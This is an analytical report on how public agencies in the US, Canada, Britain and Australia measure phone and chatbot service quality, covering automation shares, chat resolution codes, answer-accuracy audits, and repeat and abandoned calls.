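The Social Security Administration's average speed of answer in fiscal 2026 was 5.6 minutes, and no callers got a busy message in the last six months, according to *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026*. The average met the 6-minute target in the agency's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027*. The target for fiscal 2027 is 3 minutes.

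The claim that call routing and automation handled 40 percent of calls in fiscal 2026 is harder to interpret. Automation handled 27 percent of the calls SSA received in the first seven months. If calls kept arriving at the same rate, automation would have had to handle almost 60 percent of them in the remaining five months to reach 40 percent for the year.

A more likely explanation is that SSA divided by the callers it served instead of the calls it received. On that basis, the figure for the first seven months was 37 percent, already close to 40. SSA seems to have done something similar before. In its performance report, it states that self-service or callbacks handled "nearly 90 percent of calls" in fiscal 2025. Self-service and callbacks accounted for 86 percent of the callers SSA served that year, but only 63 percent of the calls it received. Leaving unserved callers out of the denominator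 makes automation's share look larger.

SSA's comparisons with the past also use different starting points. *SSA Testimony FY 2027 Budget* (Social Security Administration, 2026) compares the average for a single month, May 2026, with 42 minutes, the highest monthly average in fiscal 2024. In August the Social Security Administration (2026) announced that speed of answer had fallen from 34 minutes in fiscal 2024 to 0.6 minutes in July 2026. The 34 minutes matches the average for October to April, while the full-year average was about 28. Using the full-year average would have made little difference, because the reduction rounds to 98 percent either way.

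How SSA counts callbacks matters more. If it still counts them as it did in fiscal 2025, an average wait of 0.6 minutes could mean that nearly everyone gets through in under a minute, or that nine callers in ten accept a callback and the tenth holds for six minutes. Publishing the number of callbacks and the average wait for them would show which is true. Democratic senators reported in April 2026 that phone waits were more than ten times as long as the agency claimed on its website (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Democrats say cuts to social security have caused 'customer service chaos'*, 2026).

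In its performance report, SSA credits the phone system with "improving call containment" and reducing staff workload. Its only target for the national line is average speed of answer. It also sets targets for avoiding overpayments in its benefit programmes, but these don't measure whether a phone call led to the right payment.

### "Resolved or deflected"

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS, audited the agency's chat services and found problems with both the definition of a resolved chat and the data. Its report, *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), covers the chatbot and the live chat run by the IRS's collection department.

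A taxpayer starts with the chatbot, which gives prepared answers and doesn't use generative AI. At the end of that conversation, the taxpayer can ask to chat with an employee. In chats where the taxpayer has proved their identity, the employee can discuss the account and set up a payment plan. When the chat ends, the employee has to choose one of three codes:

- *Resolved or deflected*: the employee satisfied the inquiry or referred the taxpayer to another part of the IRS.
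- *Disconnected*: the taxpayer or the employee left, or the connection failed.
- *Referred to ACS*: the employee couldn't resolve the inquiry and told the taxpayer to phone the collection department, whose system the IRS abbreviates as ACS.

These codes treat two very similar events in opposite ways. A chat counts as resolved if the employee sends the taxpayer to another department, but as unresolved if the employee sends them to the collection department's own phone line.

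A referral can be the right answer, for example when someone asks the collection chat about something else. But the receiving department still has to deal with the question, and managers can't tell from the code whether it did. The "disconnected" code has the opposite weakness, since it may include people who got their answer and closed the window without saying goodbye.

TIGTA classed 46 percent of live chats between taxpayers and employees from February 2023 to December 2024 as resolved. Taxpayers reached these employees through the chatbot, but the figure isn't a success rate for the chatbot itself.

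| How the live chat ended | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved or deflected | 290,181 | 46% |
| Abandoned before an employee joined | 136,838 | 22% |
| Disconnected | 127,288 | 20% |
| Referred to the collection phone line | 81,377 | 13% |

The IRS normally leaves abandoned chats out when it assesses performance. Without them, the resolved share of the same records would be 58 percent. TIGTA included them to show how many people had left without help. The number of abandoned chats roughly tripled between 2023 and 2024, partly because data for January 2023 were missing.

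Both percentages come from poor records. The reports contained 635,684 closing codes for only 613,056 live chats. Some employees had closed chats without choosing a code, and others had chosen more than one. Managers knew that the totals didn't match but hadn't found out why.

Other reports were wrong. One showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allowed at most three. IRS technicians thought the cause might be employees leaving finished chats open, which would inflate the measured length of each conversation. By December 2025, the IRS and its supplier still hadn't found the root cause.

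The IRS had no performance measures for either the chatbot or the live chat, yet it made the live chat permanent in June 2025. It knew how many chatbot sessions took place, but not how many of them settled an inquiry or prevented a phone call. Officials had credited chatbots with reducing demand on the phone lines, but TIGTA found that the agency had no analysis to support the claim. The chatbot may well have reduced calls, but so might other things, including people giving up.

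The IRS agreed with all nine of TIGTA's recommendations. It introduced new resolution codes in January 2026 and is looking at ways to make the software require exactly one code per chat. That would fix the arithmetic, but the 46 percent could become a useful measure only if the IRS also separated "resolved" from "deflected".

### From level of service to customer response rate

For phone calls, the IRS long relied on "level of service", roughly the share of callers who reach an employee, out of those who try to. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent organisation within the IRS that helps taxpayers, criticised the measure for leaving out the quality of the help. In *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, the Advocate asked for a replacement based on outcomes, including whether the first contact resolved the problem and how moving staff to the phones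 affected the backlog of paper cases.

The concern about paper resembles the one about Social Security's field offices. An agency can improve its phone figures by moving staff from casework to the phones. Callers then get through faster, but they are told that their cases are still waiting.

The IRS replaced level of service on 26 January 2026 with an "assistor service rate", which adds live chats to the phone calls. It then planned a broader "customer response rate" for 1 October 2026, provided that its leadership approved. This would also include paper cases such as account adjustments, identity theft and inquiries about refunds. The IRS describes the calculation in words that amount to this formula:

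customer response rate = (calls and chats answered + paper cases closed) ÷ (calls and chats received + paper cases received)

Including paper is an improvement, because an agency that neglected its casework to answer the phone would see its gain in one part of the formula offset by a loss in the other. But the IRS describes the result as the overall percentage of taxpayer inquiries "resolved", while the formula counts only calls answered and cases closed.

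For example, a father might be waiting for a late refund that includes a tax credit for his children. He sends a written inquiry, then calls twice to ask about it, and both times an employee tells him that his case is in the queue. Eventually the IRS closes the case, wrongly telling him that no refund is due. His one inquiry has added three items to both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the IRS scores 100 percent on it even though he still has no refund.

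The yearly totals are also a problem because the cases the IRS closes in a year may not be the ones it received that year. If it clears a large backlog from the year before, it could close more paper cases than it receives, and the surplus would offset unanswered calls in the overall rate.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service classes its recommendation as partially adopted. It thinks the new rate could fully meet the recommendation, but only if it measures whether the taxpayer's issue was resolved, not just whether the taxpayer reached an employee, a voicebot or a chatbot.

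### The people nobody surveys

Surveys are the usual way to measure quality alongside figures like these, and both agencies survey some of the people they serve. SSA's 87 percent first contact resolution rate, for example, covers only callers who spoke to an employee and then answered the survey.

The audit's totals give a range for the share of all calls that were resolved. If the 87 percent holds for everyone who spoke to staff, then staff resolved about 29 million calls, or 31 percent of the 93.5 million that SSA received. The overall rate would stay at 31 percent if automation resolved none of its 34.7 million calls and rise to 68 percent if it resolved them all. The remaining calls ended without service. The survey can't narrow this range because SSA doesn't survey callers whose calls automation handled.

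SSA collects feedback on automated calls through a form on its website, but the form covers every kind of contact with the agency, and callers have to look for it. Those who do are probably unusually annoyed or pleased, so their answers wouldn't be a good substitute for a survey at the end of the call.

The IRS collection department had even less feedback from users. It hadn't surveyed people after live chats since September 2022. Its chatbot asked two questions, including whether the information was helpful, and then thanked people for helping to improve the service. When TIGTA asked for the results, officials said nobody collected or reviewed the answers.

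The IRS told the Advocate that it already collects survey data on chatbots and voicebots, including whether the bot helped with the issue, and lets people leave comments. The collection chatbot's survey had no space for comments, so the IRS was probably referring to other bots. Even for those bots, the Advocate objected that satisfaction scores alone can't show why a conversation failed.

Phone surveys at the IRS have a similar gap. The agency invites a sample of callers to give feedback at the end of their call, so the survey misses those whose call drops or goes to the wrong department. The IRS can count callers who hang up while waiting, but once someone is talking to an employee, it has to review recordings by hand to tell reliably whether the caller, the employee or a technical fault ended the call.

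The Advocate suggested asking callers at the start of the call whether they would take a survey, and taking their contact details so that the IRS could hear from some of the people whose calls dropped. The IRS didn't adopt the recommendation to track why calls disconnect, and the Advocate has closed it.

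## How often are the answers correct?

A phone log can show that a caller got an answer, but only someone who knows the rules can check whether it was right. Auditors in Canada and the United States have checked calls that tax agency staff answered in 2025. The Canadian auditors also asked the Canadian agency's chatbot a few questions. The staff results matter for judging AI agents because an agent that makes mistakes could still do better than the people it replaces.

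The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) collects taxes and administers benefits, including the Canada Child Benefit. Staff at its eight contact centres answered just over 10 million calls in the year to March 2025, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025).

### The test calls

In a test call, the caller asks a question with a known answer and checks the reply against it. The Canadian auditors made 167 of these calls between February and May 2025, including 17 to a line for the northern territories. They asked only general questions. Test callers have no real claims, so they can't easily ask about the progress of one.

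| Subject | Accurate answers | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 56% | 33% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% |
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% |

The auditors wrote that they asked "a maximum of 5 questions", which could mean five per call or five altogether. They didn't publish the questions, how they chose them or how they marked the answers.

They didn't publish the number of calls on each subject either. François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible for the agency, told MPs that the result they were criticising came from 50 calls, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Evidence, Number 025* (2026). The true number may well be close to 50, since 48 answers on each subject would produce all six percentages in the table. It can't be exactly 50, because 17 percent of 50 is 8.5.

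If 27 of 48 answers on benefits were accurate, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 42 to 69 percent. For individual taxes, 8 accurate answers out of 48 give an interval of 9 to 30 percent. (The intervals here use Wilson's method, which suits small samples.) A test of this size can therefore show that staff did worse on individual tax questions than on benefit questions, but not whether they did better on benefits than on business taxes.

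Champagne contrasted the 50 calls with the 32 million the agency receives each year. Wayne Long, the secretary of state for the agency, made a similar point about all 167 calls, Medicine Hat News (2025) reported. This objection is weak because a random sample of 50 has almost the same margin of error whether it comes from 32 million calls or 32,000.

The choice of questions is a bigger problem, because the confidence interval allows for chance in which employee answers the phone but not in which questions the auditors chose. If they asked the same five questions throughout, one or two hard ones could account for much of the 17 percent.

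### Accurate but incomplete

An accurate answer can still cost someone money. Suppose a benefit pays $400 a month from the date of the claim, but claimants can have it backdated by three months if they tick a box on the form. A father asks whether he qualifies. An employee tells him, truthfully, that he does and that he can apply online. He applies that evening, doesn't notice the box and loses $1,200.

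A reviewer who checked only accuracy would pass that call. The father would probably have thanked the employee, and if he had been typing to Intercom's Fin instead, Intercom would have counted his thanks as a confirmed resolution.

In the Canadian test, staff gave a full and correct answer to a third of the benefit questions, assuming that every complete answer was also accurate. Another 23 percent of their answers were correct but incomplete, like the one the father got, and 44 percent were inaccurate. On individual taxes, the accuracy and completeness scores were the same, so staff who answered correctly apparently also answered fully.

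Completeness is harder to mark because someone has to decide what a full answer includes. A language model can easily list every exception to a benefit rule. That reply would be complete, but few callers could follow it over the phone. Evaluators who reward completeness therefore also need to check whether people understood the answer and knew what to do next.

### Real callers got better answers

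The Canadian auditors also listened to a representative sample of 153 recorded calls, 51 on each subject. Unlike the test calls, these included questions about the caller's own account, such as the status of a Canada Child Benefit application.

| Subject | General questions: accurate | General questions: complete | Account questions: accurate | Account questions: complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 89% | 89% | 98% | 90% |
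| Business taxes | 80% | 80% | 71% | 61% |
| Individual taxes | 50% | 38% | 93% | 86% |

Staff answered general benefit questions accurately in 89 percent of these calls, compared with 56 percent of the test calls. The auditors don't give the number of calls, but the 89 percent probably comes from only nine. Nine general calls on benefits, ten on business taxes and eight on individual taxes would reproduce every percentage in the table. Eight accurate calls out of nine give an interval of 56 to 98 percent, which overlaps with the interval for the test calls.

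Chance could therefore explain some of the difference. Real callers may also ask easier questions. The auditors' "general" category includes requests for the contact details of another part of the agency, which are presumably easier to answer than questions about who is eligible for a benefit.

Only about a fifth of the calls that staff answer are general. If that share holds for benefits, and staff got 56 percent of the general questions and 98 percent of the account questions right, they would answer about 90 percent of benefit calls correctly. So despite the poor result in the test calls, the service could be fairly good for most people who call about a benefit, provided they get through.

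The Canada Revenue Agency accepted the findings but pointed to its own reviews. Its briefing for MPs, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), claims 94 percent accuracy on account questions and says the Auditor General confirmed this. Her figures support the claim for benefits and individual taxes, but not for business taxes, where accuracy was 71 percent. Elsewhere, the briefing gives 94 percent as the result for all the calls the agency reviewed, including general ones.

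The briefing also made the test call results look worse than they were. It gave 17 percent as the accuracy rate for all 167 calls, but that figure covered only questions about individual taxes. The average across the three subjects was about 42 percent. Gérard Deltell, an opposition MP, made the same mistake when he told Champagne that 83 percent of the information callers received was wrong.

Champagne argued that the Auditor General reached the same figures as the agency when she used its method, and he put the agency's success rate at 90 percent. The recorded calls roughly support that rate. Staff probably gave accurate answers in 130 of the 153 calls (85 percent, with an interval of 78 to 90 percent) and complete answers in 119 (78 percent).

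### Who marks the answers

The agency's reviewers rated calls too generously, mainly on completeness. They assessed more than 132,000 recorded calls in 2024–25, and the Office of the Auditor General of Canada checked a sample of 51 of those assessments. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 31 assessments of calls about individual taxes, ten about benefits and ten about business taxes.

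| Result for the 51 calls | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agency rated the call accurate and complete | 45 | 88% |
| Auditors rated it accurate | 43 | 84% |
| Auditors rated it complete | 34 | 67% |

In one case, the agency's reviewer marked a call as accurate after checking only one answer, although the employee's other answers were wrong. The auditors also found that after a reviewer identified wrong information, nobody corrected it for the caller. An agency that reviews calls only to score its staff can leave citizens believing information it knows is wrong.

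A caller who acts on bad advice has some protection. The agency can cancel penalties and interest if its incorrect information contributed to them, but the caller has to apply, and officials decide case by case. This wouldn't help the father who missed out on $1,200, because he had no penalties or interest to cancel.

Accuracy and completeness together made up 9 percent of an employee's performance score ("less than 9%" in the audit's summary), while keeping calls short and sticking to the schedule made up 45 percent. Auditor General Karen Hogan, speaking to MPs, blamed inaccurate answers on poor tools and too little emphasis on accuracy, including in how the agency evaluates staff (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*).

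Her explanation is plausible, but the audit didn't test it. The same employees, under the same scoring system, answered nearly all the account questions on benefits correctly. Those questions may be easier, since the employee can often read the answer off a screen.

The agency agreed to emphasize accuracy more and promised to finish reviewing its evaluation system by September 2026. It had already cut the number of calls it assessed each month from eight per employee to five, because it couldn't afford to keep assessing eight. Assessing fewer calls won't necessarily make the results worse. In 2024–25 the agency spent more than 130,000 hours on these assessments, but they led to only 2,200 hours of coaching, feedback or training.

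### Charlie's six questions

The agency launched its chatbot, Charlie, in 2020. The version the auditors tested was rule-based, or scripted, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). Nardi (2025) reported in *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* that by December 2025 the agency had spent more than C$18 million on Charlie and people had asked it over 18 million questions.

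The auditors asked Charlie six questions, two on each subject, and it answered two accurately. Other public AI tools, which the auditors didn't name, answered five of the six accurately. This result made headlines, but with only six questions, the confidence interval for Charlie's accuracy runs from 10 to 70 percent.

The comparison with the other tools is almost as uncertain. Even if they correctly answered every question that Charlie did, only three questions separated them from Charlie. Three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four, so two equally good systems could easily differ by this much.

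However, there is good reason to think that Charlie really was worse. Hogan explained that the agency had given it only general information about personal income tax, so it struggled with business taxes. Its low score may mostly reflect this missing content. When a chatbot lacks content, it matters a great deal to someone asking about a benefit whether it gives a wrong answer or says it doesn't have one. The auditors didn't publish which Charlie did.

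Global News' *CRA says AI will help boost call centre accuracy for taxpayers* (2025) said readers were more likely to get an accurate response from Charlie than from an employee. That is true only if one compares Charlie's score for all six questions with the staff's 17 percent on individual taxes. Staff scored better than Charlie on benefits and business taxes, and on the average of the three subjects.

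### The generative replacement

The agency has since moved to a generative AI chatbot. An early version answered more than 1.5 million questions between April and August 2025. In November the agency expanded the chatbot's source material from about 6,000 web pages to over 18,000, which should fill some of Charlie's gaps.

The agency told Parliament that the new chatbot was accurate about 90 percent of the time in tests before its release. Charlie's earlier figure was 70 percent. If the agency ran both tests in a similar way, the new chatbot makes about a third as many errors. But both figures come from the agency's own testers, and Nardi doesn't describe the questions or how the testers marked the answers.

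The mix of test questions could greatly affect a chatbot's accuracy score. Between February and April 2025, people asked Charlie over 430,000 questions about the agency's electronic services, while benefits and credits were among several topics that drew only thousands of interactions during the year. If one test question in twenty concerned benefits, a chatbot could get all of those wrong and still score 95 percent. For the results to be useful to benefit claimants, the agency would have to publish a separate score for benefits questions.

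The agency also told Parliament that it couldn't determine exactly how many questions the new chatbot had answered correctly without reviewing every transcript. An estimate would be enough, and a random sample of 400 answers would estimate an accuracy rate of 90 percent to within about three percentage points. The Canada Revenue Agency keeps users' questions only temporarily, according to *CRA's online chat services*, so the reviewers would have to work fairly quickly.

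A small outside test gave a similar result to the agency's. Joseph Devaney, a tax expert, held nine conversations with the chatbot and found one plainly wrong response, according to a summary of *Can you trust the CRA's AI-powered chatbot?*. The chatbot could also give incomplete answers and had trouble with vague questions. Nine conversations are too few to distinguish a chatbot that is right 60 percent of the time from one that is right 95 percent of the time.

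The trouble with vague questions may matter more than the one error. The agency advises people to ask specific questions, in complete sentences, about one topic at a time. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know a filing deadline, but a woman who has just separated from her husband may not know that the separation affects several of her payments, so she can't ask about each of them. A good employee would ask her questions to find out which payments are affected.

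The same web page warns users that answers may not be fully accurate and adds, "Use this information at your own risk." The warning may encourage some people to check an important answer, but people who can't reach an employee, or who find the official guidance hard to read, have few ways to check it.

### What US auditors heard

For TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), American auditors listened to 200 recorded calls to five IRS phone lines from February to May 2025. Callers received inaccurate information in 14 of them, or 7 percent. In some of these cases, the employee hadn't asked enough questions to understand the problem, or had transferred the caller to the wrong department.

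The auditors judged that 52 of the 200 calls fell below the standard for quality. Some had more than one fault.

| Fault | Instances in 200 calls |
|---|---|
| The call dropped, the employee disconnected it, or a promised transfer didn't happen | 22 |
| The caller spent too long on hold | 20 |
| The employee gave inaccurate information | 14 |
| The employee was discourteous, used jargon or had a noisy background | 7 |

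Thirteen calls dropped or were cut off by the employee before the caller's issue was resolved. Everything the employee said up to then may have been correct. The accuracy rate can therefore be 93 percent even if a much smaller share of callers got what they needed.

The sample gave equal weight to two groups of phone lines, one for debts and underreported income and the other for accounts, identity theft and the Taxpayer Advocate. In the accounts group, which took more calls, 34 percent of calls were below standard, compared with 18 percent in the other. Weighted by call volume, about 28 percent of all calls to these lines fell below standard. Even with 100 recordings from the accounts group, TIGTA's range for that group's failure rate was wide, at roughly 21 to 48 percent.

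The US and Canadian error rates are hard to compare because they come from different kinds of calls. In the US, 7 percent of real calls, many of them about the caller's own account, contained inaccurate information. In Canada, 44 percent of answers to test questions about benefits were inaccurate, but on real benefit calls about the caller's own account, only 2 percent were.

TIGTA also didn't publish a separate score for completeness. The IRS's own reviews from October 2020 to July 2025 repeatedly found employees who didn't tell callers what to do next or when to expect a response. The Canadian auditors might well have marked such answers as accurate but incomplete.

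None of this shows whether IRS staff give better answers than the agency's chatbots, because TIGTA found the data on chatbot performance unreliable. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) also reported this.

### Comparing an AI agent with staff

The Canadian generative chatbot looks either much more accurate than staff or no more accurate, depending on which staff figure is used. It was right about 90 percent of the time in the agency's tests. Staff were right 56 percent of the time when auditors asked them general questions about benefits, but 89 percent of the time when real callers did. No two of these figures are based on both the same questions and the same graders.

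A fair comparison would put the same benefit questions to staff and to the AI agent. People who know the rules would then mark written copies of the answers for accuracy and completeness, without knowing which came from the AI agent. The questions should come from real inquiries where possible. The consumer group Which? tried out GOV.UK Chat with common tax questions from its readers, and an agency could use questions from its phone lines.

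The test would also need many more than six questions. If an AI agent were right 90 percent of the time and staff 80 percent, the test would need about 200 answers from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is a modest amount of work for an agency that was assessing 132,000 calls a year.

The comparison should also include callers who never reach staff. The Canadian benefit lines received about 4 million calls in 2024–25, and employees answered 1.1 million of them. Some of the rest were repeat attempts by the same people, and some callers used the automated services. Even so, a parent with a general question at ten in the evening may have to choose between a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time and no answer.

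This argument is weaker for most people who currently speak to staff. About four in five of the calls that staff answer concern the caller's own account, which the generative chatbot can't access. It can only give general information or transfer signed-in users to a live chat with an employee. Its accuracy on general questions therefore has little bearing on whether it could replace those calls.

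Employees make different mistakes from one another, so someone who calls twice may get the right answer the second time, but an AI agent that relies on an outdated page may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. If an agent gave as many answers as the Canadian chatbot, an error rate of 10 percent would mean 150,000 wrong answers in five months.

But correcting the page could fix the answer for everyone from then on, whereas an agency that finds the same mistake among its phone staff has to retrain thousands of people. An AI agent could become more accurate than staff fairly quickly if someone checks its answers and corrects the errors. People who received the old answer would still need to hear the correct one.

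An accuracy rate also counts minor and costly mistakes equally. Suppose two AI agents each get 20 of 200 benefit questions wrong. One wrongly tells 20 people that they may qualify, so they each waste an hour on a form that is refused. The other wrongly tells 20 parents that they don't qualify. They may each lose thousands of dollars, and because they believe the answer, they have no reason to call again.

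## What do repeat and abandoned calls reveal?

An agency that can't check every answer can still use its phone log to count the people who call again, without needing an expert in benefit rules. A second call about the same problem is fairly good evidence that the first one didn't solve it. People who don't call back are harder to interpret, because those who got what they needed and those who gave up look the same in the log.

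### Failure demand

John Seddon, a long-standing critic of targets in British public services, developed the idea of failure demand after looking at calls to call centres, according to the Open University's *Is some demand unnecessary?*. His publisher, Triarchy Press, defines it in the profile *John Seddon* as demand that comes from "a failure to do something or do something right for the customer". Its opposite, value demand, is the demand the service exists to meet. A man's call to claim a carer's benefit is value demand. If he rings again because nobody has told him the decision, the second call is failure demand.

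Failure demand also includes some first calls. If a confusing letter prompts 1,000 people to call once each, all 1,000 calls are failure demand, but none are repeat calls.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions analysed calls to its in-house lines for eight benefits in 2022–23, including Personal Independence Payment, a large disability benefit. It judged that better processes or communications could have avoided 31.6 million minutes of calls, or 43 percent of call time, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP customer service* (2024). It judged another 5 percent potentially avoidable and the rest unavoidable, including calls from people giving new information about their claims. The analysis left out Universal Credit and the State Pension.

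The biggest group of avoidable calls came from people asking how their claim was progressing. Many had good reason to ask, because in 2023–24 the department processed only 52 percent of new Personal Independence Payment claims within its planned 75 working days and didn't consistently tell people how long to expect to wait. The department told the auditors that some people would chase their claim anyway because they feel this speeds it up.

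An AI agent could handle calls like these without addressing their cause. If it told 10,000 people a month that their late claims were still in the queue, the agency could report 10,000 more calls handled by automation. Deciding claims faster would prevent these calls and lower that figure.

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax department, also pays Child Benefit. It put failure demand at 72 percent of its calls in 2023–24, up from 65 percent in 2018–19, according to the National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024). This broad count includes calls from people who ask about progress while HMRC is still within its target time, and from people whose own mistake led to a penalty. At least 13 percent of all calls are from people chasing progress, but HMRC has no breakdown of the other causes. The 72 percent isn't comparable with the benefits department's 43 percent, which is a share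 of minutes rather than calls.

The rise from 65 to 72 percent doesn't necessarily mean that HMRC made more mistakes. Simple questions have been moving online, so problems make up a larger share of the remaining calls. HMRC received 45.4 million calls in 2019–20 and about 36.5 million in 2023–24. If 65 percent of the earlier calls were failure demand, the number of such calls fell from about 29.5 million to 26.3 million while their share rose. But fewer calls don't prove that service improved. In February 2024, MPs on the Committee of Public Accounts concluded that HMRC's customer service had reached an all-time low.

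Two of HMRC's new digital services suggest that keeping people informed matters as well as speed. The Child Benefit service cut the time from application to payment from around 20 days to three in the simplest cases, and it texts people about the progress of their claim. HMRC also sped up VAT registration, but traders can't track their applications, and many still called or wrote to chase progress. The National Audit Office doesn't give the number of progress calls before and after either change, so this evidence is only suggestive.

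### How to count a repeat

To calculate a repeat contact rate, an agency must decide when two contacts come from the same person, when they concern the same issue, which channels to include and how long after the first contact to count another as a repeat. A mistake in any of these decisions can make the rate too high or too low.

| Decision | A rule that misses repeats | A rule that counts too many |
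|---|---|---|
| Same person | Match only people who proved their identity both times | Match every call from the same phone number |
| Same issue | Match only calls with the same topic label | Treat any later call as the same issue |
| Channel | Look only at phone calls | Count every visit to the website |
| Window | Stop after 24 hours | Keep looking for six months |

A rule that requires matching topics can miss repeat calls. When Mrs Pruitt, the invented caller whose payment stopped, first called, the phone system labelled the call as a missing payment. She began her second call by saying "agent", so it may have no topic label, and the rule would then treat the two calls as unrelated.

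The Australian department that ran Centrelink identified repeat callers by matching phone numbers over seven days. Repeat callers amounted to 36.0 percent of calls entering the network in 2011–12, 30.2 percent in 2012–13 and 33.2 percent in 2013–14, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Management of Smart Centres’ Centrelink Telephone Services* (2015). The auditors warned that a repeat call didn't necessarily mean an unresolved issue. Some welfare recipients, for example, rang several times a week to check the balance on a payment card called a BasicsCard. The department also couldn't exclude calls from office switchboards, where many people share one number.

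Other errors have the opposite effect. Someone who calls from a home phone and then from a mobile is counted as two people. The Centrelink figure reflects long queues as well as poor answers, because it includes everyone who entered the network. A person who hung up in the queue and tried again the next day counted as a repeat caller without ever getting an answer.

The repeat-call rate also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose ten people ring in a week, nine of them once and one four times, for a total of 13 calls. Of the ten callers, 10 percent are repeat callers. Of the 13 calls, three, or 23 percent, were followed by another call from the same person. Dividing the number of repeat callers by the number of calls, as the Australian definition literally does, gives 8 percent.

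The length of the repeat-call window can determine whether a failure is counted. Suppose a mother tells an AI agent on 3 March that she has changed banks. The agent replies that it has updated her details, but the change doesn't go through. Her payment, due on 28 March, doesn't arrive, and she rings the next day, 26 days after the first contact. That first contact would count as a success under a 24-hour or seven-day window, but as a failure under a 30-day window.

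A longer window makes the agency wait a month for its results and picks up more calls about unrelated matters. Some Centrelink customers report their income by phone every fortnight, so a window of two weeks or more could count them all as repeat callers unless the agency excludes completed reports. For a change that affects a payment, it would be better to end the window a few days after the next payment than to use the same number of days for everyone. Even then, the mother has to notice the problem. She would probably notice a missing payment, but perhaps not one that was slightly too low.

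### The people who don't come back

Let *f* be the share of inquiries that fail, and *r* the share of those people who contact the agency again within the window. If nobody else makes contact again, the repeat rate *R* that the agency observes is:

R = f × r

If the repeat rate is 8 percent and 40 percent of people call back after a failure, the failure rate is 8 ÷ 40, or 20 percent. The agency might then hide its phone number and lengthen its menu, so that only 20 percent call back.

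| Per 1,000 inquiries | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 200 | 200 |
| People who return after a failure | 80 | 40 |
| People who don't return after a failure | 120 | 160 |
| Repeat contact rate | 8% | 4% |

The agency could truthfully announce that it had halved repeat contacts, even though it had solved no more problems than before and another 40 people in every 1,000 had unresolved problems that it couldn't see.

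Because *r* can't exceed 100 percent, the repeat rate in this formula is a minimum for the failure rate. That no longer holds if people also call back after a success, like the BasicsCard holders. If *s* is the share of successfully served people who contact the agency again, the formula becomes:

R = f × r + (1 − f) × s

Suppose 20 percent of inquiries fail, and 40 percent of the people whose inquiries failed make contact again, as do 5 percent of those whose inquiries succeeded. The repeat rate is then 8 + 4 = 12 percent, and a third of the repeat contacts come from people whose first inquiry went well.

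HMRC's figures allow a rough estimate of *r*. In 2023, 97 percent of people who used its app and 94 percent of those who used its online personal tax account didn't ring any of its five main helplines within seven days. HMRC calls this "digital containment". The figures imply repeat rates of 3 and 6 percent. But only 88 percent of people surveyed about HMRC's digital services said they had achieved what they needed that day. If the other 12 percent is a fair estimate of the failure rate for both services, between a quarter and a half of people whose visit failed rang within a week, and HMRC would count the rest as contained.

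The estimate is rough because only about 5 percent of users answer the survey, and app users who don't log out never see it. Some people who failed at first may also have succeeded online later. The National Audit Office adds that HMRC doesn't know whether people wrote to it instead of ringing.

How many people return depends heavily on what is at stake. NENA, the American association for emergency phone numbers, estimates that 85 percent of callers redial immediately after a dropped call, according to *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems* (2024). Someone whose rent depends on a payment might be nearly as persistent, but someone asking about a small top-up has less reason to try again. The value of *r* could therefore vary widely between benefits at the same agency.

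Making a service easier to reach can also raise the repeat rate. Between 2012–13 and the following year, the number of calls Centrelink's network blocked fell from 32.5 million to 13.7 million, while the share of repeat callers rose from 30.2 to 33.2 percent. The auditors took the rise to mean that Centrelink had become slightly worse at resolving issues at the first contact. They may be right, since staff also transferred more calls. But the measure excludes blocked calls, so some of the rise could come from people whose second attempt now got through. However, the repeat rate was even higher in 2011–12, when the network blocked 33.2 million calls, so the pattern isn't consistent.

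A fall in calls can also accompany a real improvement. HMRC permanently closed its VAT registration helpline in May 2023. By September the average registration took 20 working days instead of 40, so traders probably had less reason to ring. But the closure would have reduced calls anyway, so the improvement is evident only from the processing time.

An agency could estimate *r* properly by phoning 400 randomly chosen people a month after their first contact. If 80 still had the problem and 32 of those had contacted the agency again, *r* would be 40 percent. The survey would also measure the failure rate directly, which in this case would be 20 percent. The repeat rate would still be a cheap way to watch for changes between surveys, as long as the agency ran a new survey whenever it became easier or harder to reach.

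### Callers who hang up

An abandoned call is at least as ambiguous as the absence of a repeat call. A pensioner may hang up because she has just heard the payment date in a recording, or because her phone battery is dying after 40 minutes on hold. SBS reported that when senators asked about the Centrelink audit, department head Kathryn Campbell said it wasn't clear whether people who hung up had other things to do or had found the information they needed.

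The Australian National Audit Office tried to separate the two groups. People made 56.8 million calls to Centrelink in 2013–14, and 43.1 million of them entered the network.

| What happened after the call entered the network | Calls |
|---|---|
| The caller completed a self-service transaction | 5.5 million |
| The call ended in the menu for an unknown reason | About 12.3 million |
| The caller hung up in the queue for staff | 7.8 million |
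| Staff answered | 20.8 million |

(The rows add up to more than 43.1 million because staff transferred 3.3 million calls, which the last row counts twice.)

The auditors had no data on the 12.3 million unexplained calls, so they assumed that half the callers had heard an answer from the menu and half had given up. They therefore estimated that callers abandoned just under a third of the calls that entered the network. This estimate depends mostly on the assumption, since the figure would be 18 percent if all of the unexplained callers had heard an answer and 47 percent if none had.

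An agency would be most tempted to credit its AI agent with resolving the unexplained calls. Centrelink knew that callers had completed 5.5 million transactions. To tell whether the other calls were resolved, it would have needed the software to record what each caller heard before hanging up, and a way to find out whether that met the caller's need.

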